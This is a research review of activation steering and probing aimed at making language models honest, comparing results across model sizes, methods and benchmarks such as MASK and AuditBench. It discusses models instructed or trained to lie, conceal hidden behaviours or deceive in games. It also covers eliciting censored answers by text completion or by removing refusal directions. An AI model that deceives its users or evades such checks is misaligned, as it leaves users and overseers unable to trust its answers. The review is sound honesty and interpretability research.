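A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may be a lie or an honest mistake. To test honesty, researchers need questions the model can answer and a reason for it to answer them falsely. In such tests, interventions have made models of up to 70B parameters much more honest. The effect grew with size in three Gemma models and two Llama 2 models, but not in two Qwen models. None of these studies compares sizes above 27B within one family.

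### Patching 46 attention heads

An early experiment tested only the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70B parameters. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told it to lie about whether simple statements were true. To be sure it could label the statements correctly, they kept only those that the 7B chat model labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85. Guessing would get about half of these right, so a score far below half means that the model can tell true from false and gives the opposite answer. On a set of scientific facts, the 70B model got 96% right under an honest prompt and 4% under a lying one.

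The researchers then stored activations from the honest run and patched them into the lying run. They first patched every attention head in five neighbouring layers, over the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find out which ones mattered, Campbell and colleagues patched all but one, measured accuracy on 50 statements, and repeated this for each head. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy in only 46 cases, and those 46 heads make up 0.9% of all the heads in the model. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%, more than patching all 320 did. Some of the other heads may work against the honest answer.

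Patching the last token alone raised accuracy only from 4% to 9%, so the patch doesn't simply overwrite a finished answer at the end of the prompt. The patch also worked on other topics and prompts, though unevenly. Patching the same 46 heads brought accuracy to at least 89% on all six topics with one other pair of honest and lying prompts, but to only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical elements with the original pair.

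Like any patching experiment, this one can't show that a single honesty direction is responsible for the effect. Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on the honest run and tested them on the lying run. Before about layer 23, many of the probes still worked there. After that layer, many labelled true statements false and false ones true. The model may therefore first represent whether the statement is true and then reverse that representation to lie.

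A result from one model can't show whether the effect changes with model size. The statements would have suited a comparison with the 7B model, which knew the answers, but the prompts telling models to lie worked poorly on the 7B and 13B chat models. If a model doesn't lie consistently, an intervention has little to correct, so it could look weak in a small model for that reason alone.

### How MASK separates belief from assertion

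MASK records each model's beliefs as well as its statements under pressure. Every example concerns one proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Ren and colleagues use a second model to extract the value stated in each response and a program to compare the values.

The honesty score doesn't depend on the true poverty rate, so a model that sticks to a mistaken figure under pressure still counts as honest. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic result 86% of the time.

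The MASK score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so an intervention can raise the score by making a model dodge the question. MASK also doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can count as lies. A small model may score well partly because it has fewer stable beliefs to contradict.

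Whether larger models lie more before any steering also depends on the test, so the amount of lying left for steering to remove could rise or fall with size. On MASK, models trained with more compute tended to lie more. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on prompts that gave no reason to deceive and found a weak tendency for larger open models to deceive less, with size accounting for about a third of the variation.

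Ren and colleagues tried one intervention on activations, the trained adapter that Zou and colleagues had used on TruthfulQA. Its target for a later layer was

r = h + αv

where h is the layer's ordinary activation and v is the contrast vector between an honest and a dishonest prompt. They trained the adapter in earlier layers until the later activations came close to r.

The adapter raised the honesty score by 6.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 13.1 points in Llama-2-13B, the only two models tested. With 1,500 examples, the choice of questions alone probably can't explain a difference that large, although another training run might give different gains. On TruthfulQA, the same kind of adapter helped the two sizes almost equally. The 13B model's extra gain may be specific to lying under pressure, but it could equally come from chance variation in training. An instruction to be honest helped the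 7B model more.

### Spreading the push across layers

A wider comparison came in December 2025. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1B to 14B parameters. They found a direction at each layer from honest and dishonest prompts, much as Zou and colleagues had. They then pushed along these directions at many layers at once, with a strength that followed a bell curve:

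α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer that gets the strongest push and σ sets how far the push spreads. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

According to their abstract, this beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models, but their conclusion gives five of seven for the comparison with single-layer steering. They tuned μ and σ on a quarter of MASK but reported scores on the whole benchmark, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

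They state scores for four of the models, arranged here by family and size.

| Model | Honesty without steering | Honesty with depth-weighted steering | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 38.0% | 17.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 32.9% | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0% | 33.9% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4% | 30.1% | 6.7 |

Doubling the number of parameters in the Qwen models left the gain in honesty almost unchanged. For the Llama models, at 1B, 3B and 8B, Góral and colleagues report that honesty under their method increases consistently with size. That could mean that the gains grow, or only that the scores after steering do, which could happen without stronger steering if the larger models started out more honest. Model family clearly matters, because the 8B Llama model gained two and a half times as much as the 7B Qwen model.

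The effect also depends on the steering method. Steering a single layer lowered honesty by about 2.5 points in both Qwen models but raised it by 21.8 points in Mistral, more than the bell curve did. Someone who tried only single-layer steering would have concluded that Mistral has a usable honesty direction and Qwen2.5 doesn't.

Góral and colleagues also compared ways of spreading the same total push across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A bell curve did better than an even spread, a random spread, or a block of neighbouring layers. However, they didn't match the push between models, because their formula doesn't account for activation length.

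### Honesty steering at 70B

The largest gains on MASK come from Llama-3.3-70B, which Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They repeated most of their tests on Qwen3.6-27B.

They found the honesty direction with 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. Logistic regression on the average activation over each response gave a direction v̂, with length 1, and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. For any token, ρ = h·v̂ measures how far its activation lies along the direction. The researchers used these quantities to steer in three ways:

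- The fixed push adds the same vector at every token, h′ = h + αv. The vector v points along v̂ and is as long as the gap between the honest and dishonest averages.
- The target method changes only tokens whose ρ is below m. It moves them all to one point s beyond the honest average, h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- The mirror method also leaves tokens above m alone, but moves the others in proportion to their distance from it, h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂. With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below.

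Suppose m is 0 and α is 4, the chosen mirror strength. A token at −3 moves to 21, while a token at −0.1 moves only to 0.7. The target method would move both to the same distant point, however close to the boundary they started.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on their own scenarios and kept those settings for MASK, so tuning did not inflate these scores.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
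|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Fixed push | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Target method | 78.4% | 81.2% |
| Mirror method | 76.0% | 75.5% |

All three methods helped the larger model more, raising its score by 22 to 28 points, compared with 13 to 16 for the smaller model. The larger model had more room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. The target method closed 59% of the gap to a perfect score in the 70B model and 41% in the 27B model. The other two methods also closed more of the gap in the 70B model, though the two models differed less. The gains were largest when the model was lying about well-known facts or facts in its prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics.

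In the researchers' own scenarios, which model responded more to steering depended on the method. A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 100 under honest and lying prompts, and steering closed part of the gap between the two scores. The target method closed 77% of the gap in the 70B model and 56% in the 27B model, while the fixed push closed 74% in the 70B model and 78% in the 27B model. The two models also come from different families and generations, and either difference could outweigh the effect of size.

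Much of the effect seems to come from changing how the model processes its instructions. To get these results, Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including those in the prompt that ordered the model to lie. When they steered only the answer's tokens, the target method's honesty score fell from 77 to 42 in the 70B model and from 66 to 47 in the 27B model. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the order before the model begins to answer. If so, the intervention partly makes the model less likely to follow an order to lie, which is useful but different from bringing out a truth the model was already going to hide.

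### What it costs in ability

The target method, which had the best MASK score in the 70B model, also did the most damage to the model's knowledge. It cut the score on MMLU, the academic exam, from 82.2% without steering to 65.8%. The fixed push lowered the score by about 13 points, and the mirror method lowered it to 78.9%.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the target method's loss to where ordinary text falls along the honesty direction. In the 70B model, many tokens from harmless questions lie below or close to the boundary m. The target method treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way, while the mirror method barely moves the ones near the boundary. In the 27B model, the target method lowered the MMLU score by less than one point, so the 70B model's loss may be due to where the boundary happened to fall in that model rather than to its size.

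The mirror method gives the fairest comparison between the two models, because neither lost more than about 3 points as a side effect. It raised MASK honesty by 21.9 points in the 70B model and 12.8 in the 27B model.

Another drawback was repetition in long conversations. Over five turns of questioning about a concealed failure, all three methods kept the 70B model honest, but the fixed push made it repeat itself most and the mirror method least.

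### Games, trained concealment and harmful fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues also tested whether the same direction works when nobody orders the model to lie. They used a version of the game Among Us in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates, to win. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

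The paper attributes the change to honesty because it finds that neither method measurably harms ability. But its MMLU results show that the target method does, so some of the impostors' defeats may be due to worse play. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence for the honesty explanation. Steering impostors also helped the crewmates in the 27B model.

Models trained to conceal something were the hardest case for the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested. AuditBench is a set of such models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it when asked. An AI investigator tries to discover the behaviour, and steering is one of its tools. Steering with the honesty direction from Herbster and colleagues raised the investigator's success rate from 42–44% to 83–91%.

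AuditBench already included an honesty-steering tool, but with it the investigator succeeded in only 35% to 39% of cases, slightly fewer than without steering. The models under investigation were the same, so the entire difference comes from how the researchers found and applied the direction. That difference is larger than any between model sizes in the MASK results. A weak result from a single method is therefore little evidence of what is possible in a model of that size.

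The last test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. After Herbster and colleagues trained the 70B model on risky financial data, its MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Steering was less effective against misaligned answers, whose share had risen from zero to about 41% and fell only to 24% and 21%.

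In this test and in AuditBench, the researchers took the direction from the original model, and it still worked after further training. They conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction. A weaker conclusion is safer, because strong steering along the old direction could still work even if the honesty direction had rotated somewhat. They ran neither test on the 27B model, so the results show that steering can work on trained-in dishonesty at 70B, but not whether it would work less well in a smaller model.

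### Three sizes of Gemma

Jared Glover, founder of the company CapSen AI, tested more sizes within one family in *Caught and Corrected*. The paper compares Gemma-3 models at 4B, 12B and 27B, along with Llama-3.3-70B.

The direction came from lies that the models told without being instructed to. In each of 48 scenarios, the model discovered an awkward fact, such as a defect in a product it was selling, and then had to answer a direct question about it. A grader model labelled about 6,900 responses, and Glover took the difference in mean activations between the deceptive and honest ones. Using uninstructed lies avoids a weakness of directions built from instructions, which may represent obedience to an order to lie.

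For the steering test, Glover added an explicit instruction to hide the fact. Without steering, between 0% and 7% of answers were honest in each of the four models. With steering, 77% were honest in the 4B model, 89% in the 12B model, 99% in the 27B model and 88% in Llama-3.3-70B.

This is better evidence on size than the MASK results, because the Gemma models belong to one family, went through the same procedure, and started from nearly the same rate of honest answers. Glover also scaled the shift to the length of the activations. The direction detected deception best in the 12B model, with an AUC of 0.97, against 0.84 at 4B and 0.92 at 27B, so easier detection alone does not explain the rise.

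The rise may partly reflect which version of the direction suits which model. Glover tried several versions, and the one built from all deceptive answers worked best at 4B and 70B, while one built from outright falsehoods worked best at 12B and 27B. Steering also worked at only three to nine layers, depending on the model, and in the 4B model these formed two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16. A search that missed those bands would have made the small model look much less steerable than it is.

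The honesty rate also measures disclosure more than accuracy. In one scenario, the model was selling a device whose battery lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered 4B model told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable", and the grader scored the answer as free of deception. At a higher steering strength, the same model produced incoherent text about needing to cover something up. Steering may act here partly by making the model volunteer bad news, whether or not the details are right.

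### Do the gains grow with size?

MASK gains tend to be higher in larger models, but model size may not explain the difference because the methods also vary. The gains are about 7 to 17 points in models of 7B to 14B, 13 to 16 at 27B, and 22 to 28 at 70B. The results up to 14B come from a trained adapter and from depth-weighted steering, while those at 27B and 70B come from the three methods of Herbster and colleagues, who found a direction and chose a layer separately for each model.

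The starting points aren't comparable either. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B was honest in 21% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 54%, but different judge models scored the two, and the studies may have treated evasive answers differently. Even within Herbster and colleagues' work, the unsteered 70B model scored 53.6% in one MASK test and 56.3% in another. One study also scaled its steering strength to the gap between honest and dishonest activations, while another didn't scale it at all.

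The strongest evidence comes from the few comparisons that hold the model family and method fixed. Honesty gains doubled from 7B to 13B in Llama 2, stayed level from 7B to 14B in Qwen2.5, and rose at each step from 4B to 27B in Gemma 3. This is modest evidence that honesty steering becomes more effective as models grow, at least up to 27B. The 70B results show that a much larger model can still respond strongly, but no smaller Llama 3 model was steered in the same way, so it is unclear whether the effect is still growing at that size.

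## Does it work better than prompting or training for honesty?

In an evaluation of 32 dishonest models, steering along an honesty direction worked less well than either prompting or training for honesty. In a later study of two Qwen3 models, steering beat an honesty instruction in both, but it beat fine-tuning only in the larger one. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence that the ranking of methods changes with model size.

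### Anthropic's comparison

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* on its *Alignment Science Blog*. The researchers used five kinds of test in which models make statements they believe to be false, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*.

Honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding honesty prompts raised it to 65%, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. The shorter summary attributes the whole rise to 65% to fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the tests, so the models had learned something fairly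 general.

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post by the team that steered Llama-3.3-70B, reports that steering reduced dishonesty by about 15% in Anthropic's evaluation. By comparison, raising honesty from 27% to 52% cuts dishonesty by about a third, and raising it to 65% cuts dishonesty by about half. If the 15% refers to the same average, steering reduced dishonesty less than half as much as fine-tuning alone.

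The steering vector may have been weak. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reprints a contrast that Anthropic had found effective, which consists of a single pair of answers. The model plays a child development specialist told to reassure parents and play down real symptoms, and a user asks whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. One answer begins "Yes" and admits it, while the other begins "No" and denies it. A vector computed from one such pair also contains any other difference between the answers, such as whether the model agrees with the user.

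### AxBench

The benchmark AxBench (2025) had already raised doubts about steering in general. It tests whether a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's responses. Fine-tuning and prompting for the concept both beat steering, which intervenes on the model's activations.

It's unclear how far this applies to honesty. When a model is asked to write about a particular concept, usually nothing in the model or the prompt opposes the request. But a model that is lying often has an order, an incentive or earlier training that pushes it to lie, which an honesty instruction has to overcome. Steering could therefore rank higher on honesty than on ordinary concepts.

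### Censored Qwen3 models

Casademunt and colleagues compared the methods on open-weight models that Chinese developers had trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, rather than on models made dishonest for the experiment. The Qwen3 models often make false claims about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they appear to have learned the facts.

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also handles images. They asked 90 questions on 12 topics, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 94.

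They steered each model with the difference in mean activations between honest and deceptive instructions, computed from 306 pairs. They tried two strengths at two layers, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, and used ten separate questions to choose the layer and strength.

Few-shot prompting put 16 of the model's own correct TruthfulQA answers into the conversation before the question. Text completion removed the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The model continued a document in which a "Chinese AI" had dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.

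| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.2 | 42.8 |
| Honesty or accuracy instruction | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Steering | 25.9 | 59.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 26.1 | 55.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | 25.8 | 66.1 |
| Text completion | 34.8 | 62.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 40.2 | 52.0 |

Casademunt and colleagues name text completion, few-shot prompting and honesty fine-tuning as the most reliable methods. That is a fair summary of the two models together, but steering did better in the larger one, where it gained 16.7 points and beat fine-tuning by 7.5 points. In the 8B model, it gained 8.7 points and fell 14.3 points short of fine-tuning.

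The difference between the models is clearer in how often their answers contradicted a known fact. Steering cut the share of such answers from 37% to 25% in the 32B model but left it at about 46% in the 8B model. The steered 8B model did refuse less often and mention more correct facts.

Steering gave a weak result at 8B even though the model must already have contained most of the facts that steering failed to bring out. Over ten answers to each question, the 8B model gave 26% of the reference facts without steering, 40% with steering, and 73% with fine-tuning instead. None of the fine-tuning data concerned the censored topics, so the additional facts can't have come from it.

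But size may not explain the result either. The 8B model has different training, and it writes out its reasoning even when the researchers try to turn that off. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that its censorship may also be stronger. The search had only two layers to choose from, so it could have found a good layer in one model and missed one in the other.

### How much of the gain is honesty?

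Some of the methods that beat steering may work mainly by disrupting the censorship. Few-shot prompting raised the 32B model's score considerably even when the earlier conversation contained random chat instead of factual answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses, also made answers more truthful. This benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, rewrote the responses, so the fine-tuned model may have picked up some uncensored behaviour from the originals.

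Honesty steering, too, may work partly by reducing refusals. Removing the refusal direction, which the researchers tested using existing modified versions of the models, did as well as honesty steering at 8B and only about four points worse at 32B. Adding random noise to the activations achieved very little, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

Which of these is happening doesn't matter much to someone who only wants the facts, but it matters more if the aim is to make a model honest in general, because a method that gets past one kind of censorship may have no effect on lies told for other reasons.

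### Larger open models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried text completion and few-shot prompting on three much larger censored models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.3 to 82.6 with text completion and to 76.9 with few-shot prompting. Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27.1 to 75.6 with text completion and to 50.5 with few-shot prompting. MiniMax-M2.5's rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with few-shot prompting.

The experiments did not include steering or fine-tuning because the models were too large for methods that need access to the weights. The results show that unusual prompts still work very well on large models, but not that these prompts work better than steering would. Steering also has a practical disadvantage, since the people who most want to test a very large model may be unable to run it.

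### The reply from the Llama-3.3-70B team

In their post, Herbster and colleagues cite AxBench and Anthropic's evaluation as reasons to doubt steering, but they attribute much of its poor results to the examples used to find the direction and the choice of layer. Their main evidence is that their best method cut dishonesty on MASK by about 60% in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with the 15% they attribute to Anthropic.

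This comparison somewhat overstates steering's advantage. The 60% comes from the target method, which damaged the 70B model's general ability. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time (50% would mean no loss). The mirror method cut dishonesty by 47%, and its answers were preferred about 42% of the time. That cut is still much larger than 15%, but the two results also come from different models.

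More importantly, the post gives no MASK score for the same model with an honesty instruction or after honesty fine-tuning. The better steering result therefore doesn't show whether steering beats either method, or how much of the gap between them has closed.

Their scenarios contain a partial comparison. The 70B model scored about 93 for honesty when prompted to report truthfully and about 23 when prompted to deflect. Steering raised the second score to at most 77. Replacing the bad instruction worked better than steering against it, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since only the steered model had to overcome that instruction. A fairer test would keep the instruction to deflect, add one to be honest, and check whether the model scores above 77.

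The explanation about layers is plausible, since the best layer was about 30% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but 50% of the way through Qwen3.6-27B.

The evidence is mixed on how much the examples used to build a direction matter. On AuditBench, the new direction and method did far better than an older honesty-steering tool. But Casademunt and colleagues found that a vector built from 306 pairs of examples did about as well as one built from Anthropic's single pair, so adding more examples is apparently not enough. Herbster and colleagues used full answers that the model itself had written in realistic situations, which may explain the better result.

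### Training a direction into the weights

Researchers can also combine steering with training. *Representation Tuning* (2024) started with honesty vectors that changed the answers of Llama-2-13B-chat when added to its activations. It then fine-tuned the model both to produce the right text and to bring its activations into line with the vectors. This had a stronger effect than adding the vectors at run time and generalized better than fine-tuning on the text alone.

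*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another against it, then steers the model with the difference between their weights. This raised the share of correct answers on factual questions with misleading hints from 66% to 76%, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Activation steering strong enough to have a similar effect reduced the model's performance.

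These results suggest that the effect of a fixed push at run time is probably a lower bound on what an internal direction can do. They also make it harder to compare models of different sizes, because training that produces a strong effect in one model may change how that model uses the direction.

### Does the ranking change with size?

Larger models might follow an honesty instruction better, which would make steering look weaker by comparison even if its effect stayed the same. For example, if steering added 20 points to the honesty scores of both a small and a large model, while an instruction added 10 points to the small model's score and 30 to the large one's, steering would be the better method only in the small model.

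*AntiPaSTO* (2026) fits this idea for small models. It trains a steering method on pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "honest" or "dishonest". With 800 such pairs, the method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a set of everyday moral dilemmas in Gemma-3-1B, according to the paper's abstract. A 1B model may be bad at following the prompts, but the method is also more powerful than adding a fixed vector, so its lead over prompting can't be attributed to the model's size alone.

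However, comparisons between two model sizes don't support the idea. In the MASK tests by Ren and colleagues, an honesty instruction helped the smaller Llama 2 model more than the larger one. In the Qwen3 models, the instruction added 2.6 points at 8B and 9.5 at 32B, but steering's gain grew as well, so its lead over the instruction barely changed, from 6 points in the smaller model to 7 in the larger.

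The type of prompt matters as much as whether one is used. Few-shot prompting tied with steering at 8B and beat it by almost 7 points at 32B, so a researcher who used few-shot prompting as the baseline would conclude that steering falls behind in larger models. A comparison with fine-tuning would suggest the opposite, because steering overtakes fine-tuning as models get larger.

To test how well models detect false answers, Casademunt and colleagues asked them to classify their own answers as if another model had written them. Balanced accuracy was 83% at 8B and 86% at 32B, while a linear probe scored 83% at 8B and 71% at 32B. Asking was clearly better only in the larger model, but mostly because the probe got worse, so the change in ranking should be interpreted with care.

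A proper test would give models of several sizes from one family the same reasons to lie. Researchers would measure honesty with no intervention, with an instruction to be honest, with steering, and with both. If steering alone improved honesty equally at every size but added less to the instruction's effect as models grew, then larger models would be easier to instruct, and the direction would be no weaker in them.

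## Why can a direction reveal the truth but fail to change the answer?

Shifting a direction can leave the answer unchanged even when the direction separates true from false statements almost perfectly, because a probe finds the information that is easiest to read and later layers may use different information. Steering can also fail because researchers choose the wrong layer, steer too weakly or test a model whose answers have little room to change. Some of these causes could depend on model size, but the main experiments on this problem steered only models with 7B to 14B parameters.

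### A worked example

Suppose that truth affects the activations at one layer of a model along two perpendicular axes. The averages for true and false statements are four units apart on the first axis and one unit apart on the second. Individual statements scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of one unit on each axis. The later layers use only the second axis to compute the answer.

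A probe on the first axis classifies about 98% of statements correctly, because its cutoff is halfway between the averages for true and false statements, two standard deviations from each. But steering along that axis doesn't change the answer at any strength, and neither does ablating it. A probe on the second axis is right only 69% of the time, but shifting the average false statement one unit along that axis produces the same answer as the average true statement.

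A probe that used both axes would be 98.0% accurate, compared with 97.7% for the first axis alone. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe includes the second axis, which affects the answer. The difference-in-means direction includes both, with four units along the first axis and one along the second. Adding that whole vector changes the answer, but a push of length one in the same direction moves the activation only 0.24 units along the second axis. Someone who kept the push short to protect the model's other abilities might see no effect.

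*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the opposite illusion, which patching can create. Suppose a third axis affects the answer but has the same values for true and false statements. Patching from an average true statement into an average false one, along a direction that mixes the first and third axes equally, moves the activation two units along each axis and so changes the answer. The edit is 2.8 units long, shorter than the natural distance of 4.1 units between the two averages, so checking its length would not expose the illusion.

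*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching along one such direction in an MLP cut the gap between two answers' scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP widened it by 8%. The danger is greatest when researchers find a direction by searching for whatever changes the answer, as in the work that mapped cones of truth directions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

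### General and domain-specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that a model has many truth directions, some that work for every kind of truth and some that work for only one. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. Its AUC there was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. But a probe trained on all the data together worked on every kind, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had missed.

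To isolate directions of each type, they worked in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all the domains, remove its direction from every activation, and train another probe on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of general directions at right angles to each other.
2. With the general directions removed, train separate probes for each domain. Any truth these probes find must lie along some other direction.

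The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Each direction from the second stage did well on its own domain but was close to chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with one general direction and 14 specific ones while it answered 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

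diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q)

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. That is a tiny effect compared with the results of other researchers, who flipped models' verdicts on simple statements.

Neither type of direction had much effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer. In the tenth of questions where it was most confident of the right answer, the specific directions added 0.10 and the general one subtracted 0.11. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct one unchanged. So they made the model more confident in answers it already preferred, but didn't reliably change its choice.

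Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. However, SimpleQA tests only factual knowledge, so it favours directions learned from facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

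A consistent fall of 0.07 is still an effect, so the later layers evidently respond to the general direction, but not in the intended way. The results are for one strength at one layer, so a different setting might have helped.

Their method of comparing probes points to another way in which reading and steering can come apart. The usual measure of whether two directions a and b agree is the cosine of the angle between them. Ying and colleagues weighted it by how the activations vary:

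cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lies in fewer than 100.

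A probe's vector can therefore point largely along dimensions in which activations barely vary and lose little accuracy. But steering with that vector also moves the activation along those dimensions. Part of the shift then takes the activation outside its normal range, and less of it falls along the dimensions that carry truth. This would help explain why vectors from accurate probes can have little effect on a model's answers, though Ying and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

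The experiment doesn't show whether steering changes outputs more in larger models, because all the steering was done on an 8B model. Most of the probing was done on a 70B model, and where both models were probed, the results were very similar. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both models. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B.

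### Used and unused parts of one direction

A single truth direction can combine parts that affect the answer with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split up a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They had told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly, answering "True" or "False". The probe's score for an activation h is approximately

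w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where w is the truth direction, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is that feature's own direction. The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the truth direction. They ranked them again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to a small change in fᵢ. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

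Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The 27% came from ablating 54 shared features, so it overstates the contrast. With 16 features in each group, ablating the shared ones changed about 13%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

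The strength of the intervention doesn't explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 14% of the activation's length and the shared ones only 6%, yet removing the shared ones changed twice as many answers. Selecting features by both their activity and their alignment worked best. Removing 16 of those features changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the entire truth direction, which changed 18.1%. So the model does use this direction, but a feature's alignment with it poorly predicts how much that feature affects the answers.

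In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% and did not make it honest. The removal turned 86 "True" answers into "False" and only 4 "False" answers into "True". The features seem to have carried evidence for "True", so without them the model answered "False" more often, whether or not that was correct.

### Truth, or the answer about to be given?

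A direction that seems to track truth may instead track the answer the model is about to give. The two are hard to tell apart when the model answers honestly. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements under three instructions: be truthful, be deceptive, or simply assess the statement. They trained probes to predict whether the instruction called for the answer "True" or "False". The probes were very accurate under all three instructions, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

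Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual information and swaps the answer in later layers. They acknowledge that probes can't prove this, and they tested no interventions.

The results fit other explanations just as well. Under the deceptive instruction, the expected answer to every false statement is "True". Because the researchers trained new probes for each instruction, a probe could predict that answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the result, or directly from a representation of the coming answer. Telling these apart would require training a probe on honest answers and applying it unchanged to lies. The probe would still classify the statements correctly only if it tracks truth rather than the answer.

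Jayabahu (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026) used a game to make this comparison. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time.

With allies, telling the truth and complying with the task produce the same answer, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. With rivals, the two answers are always opposite. If the same probe is scored both ways on rivals, then

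AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

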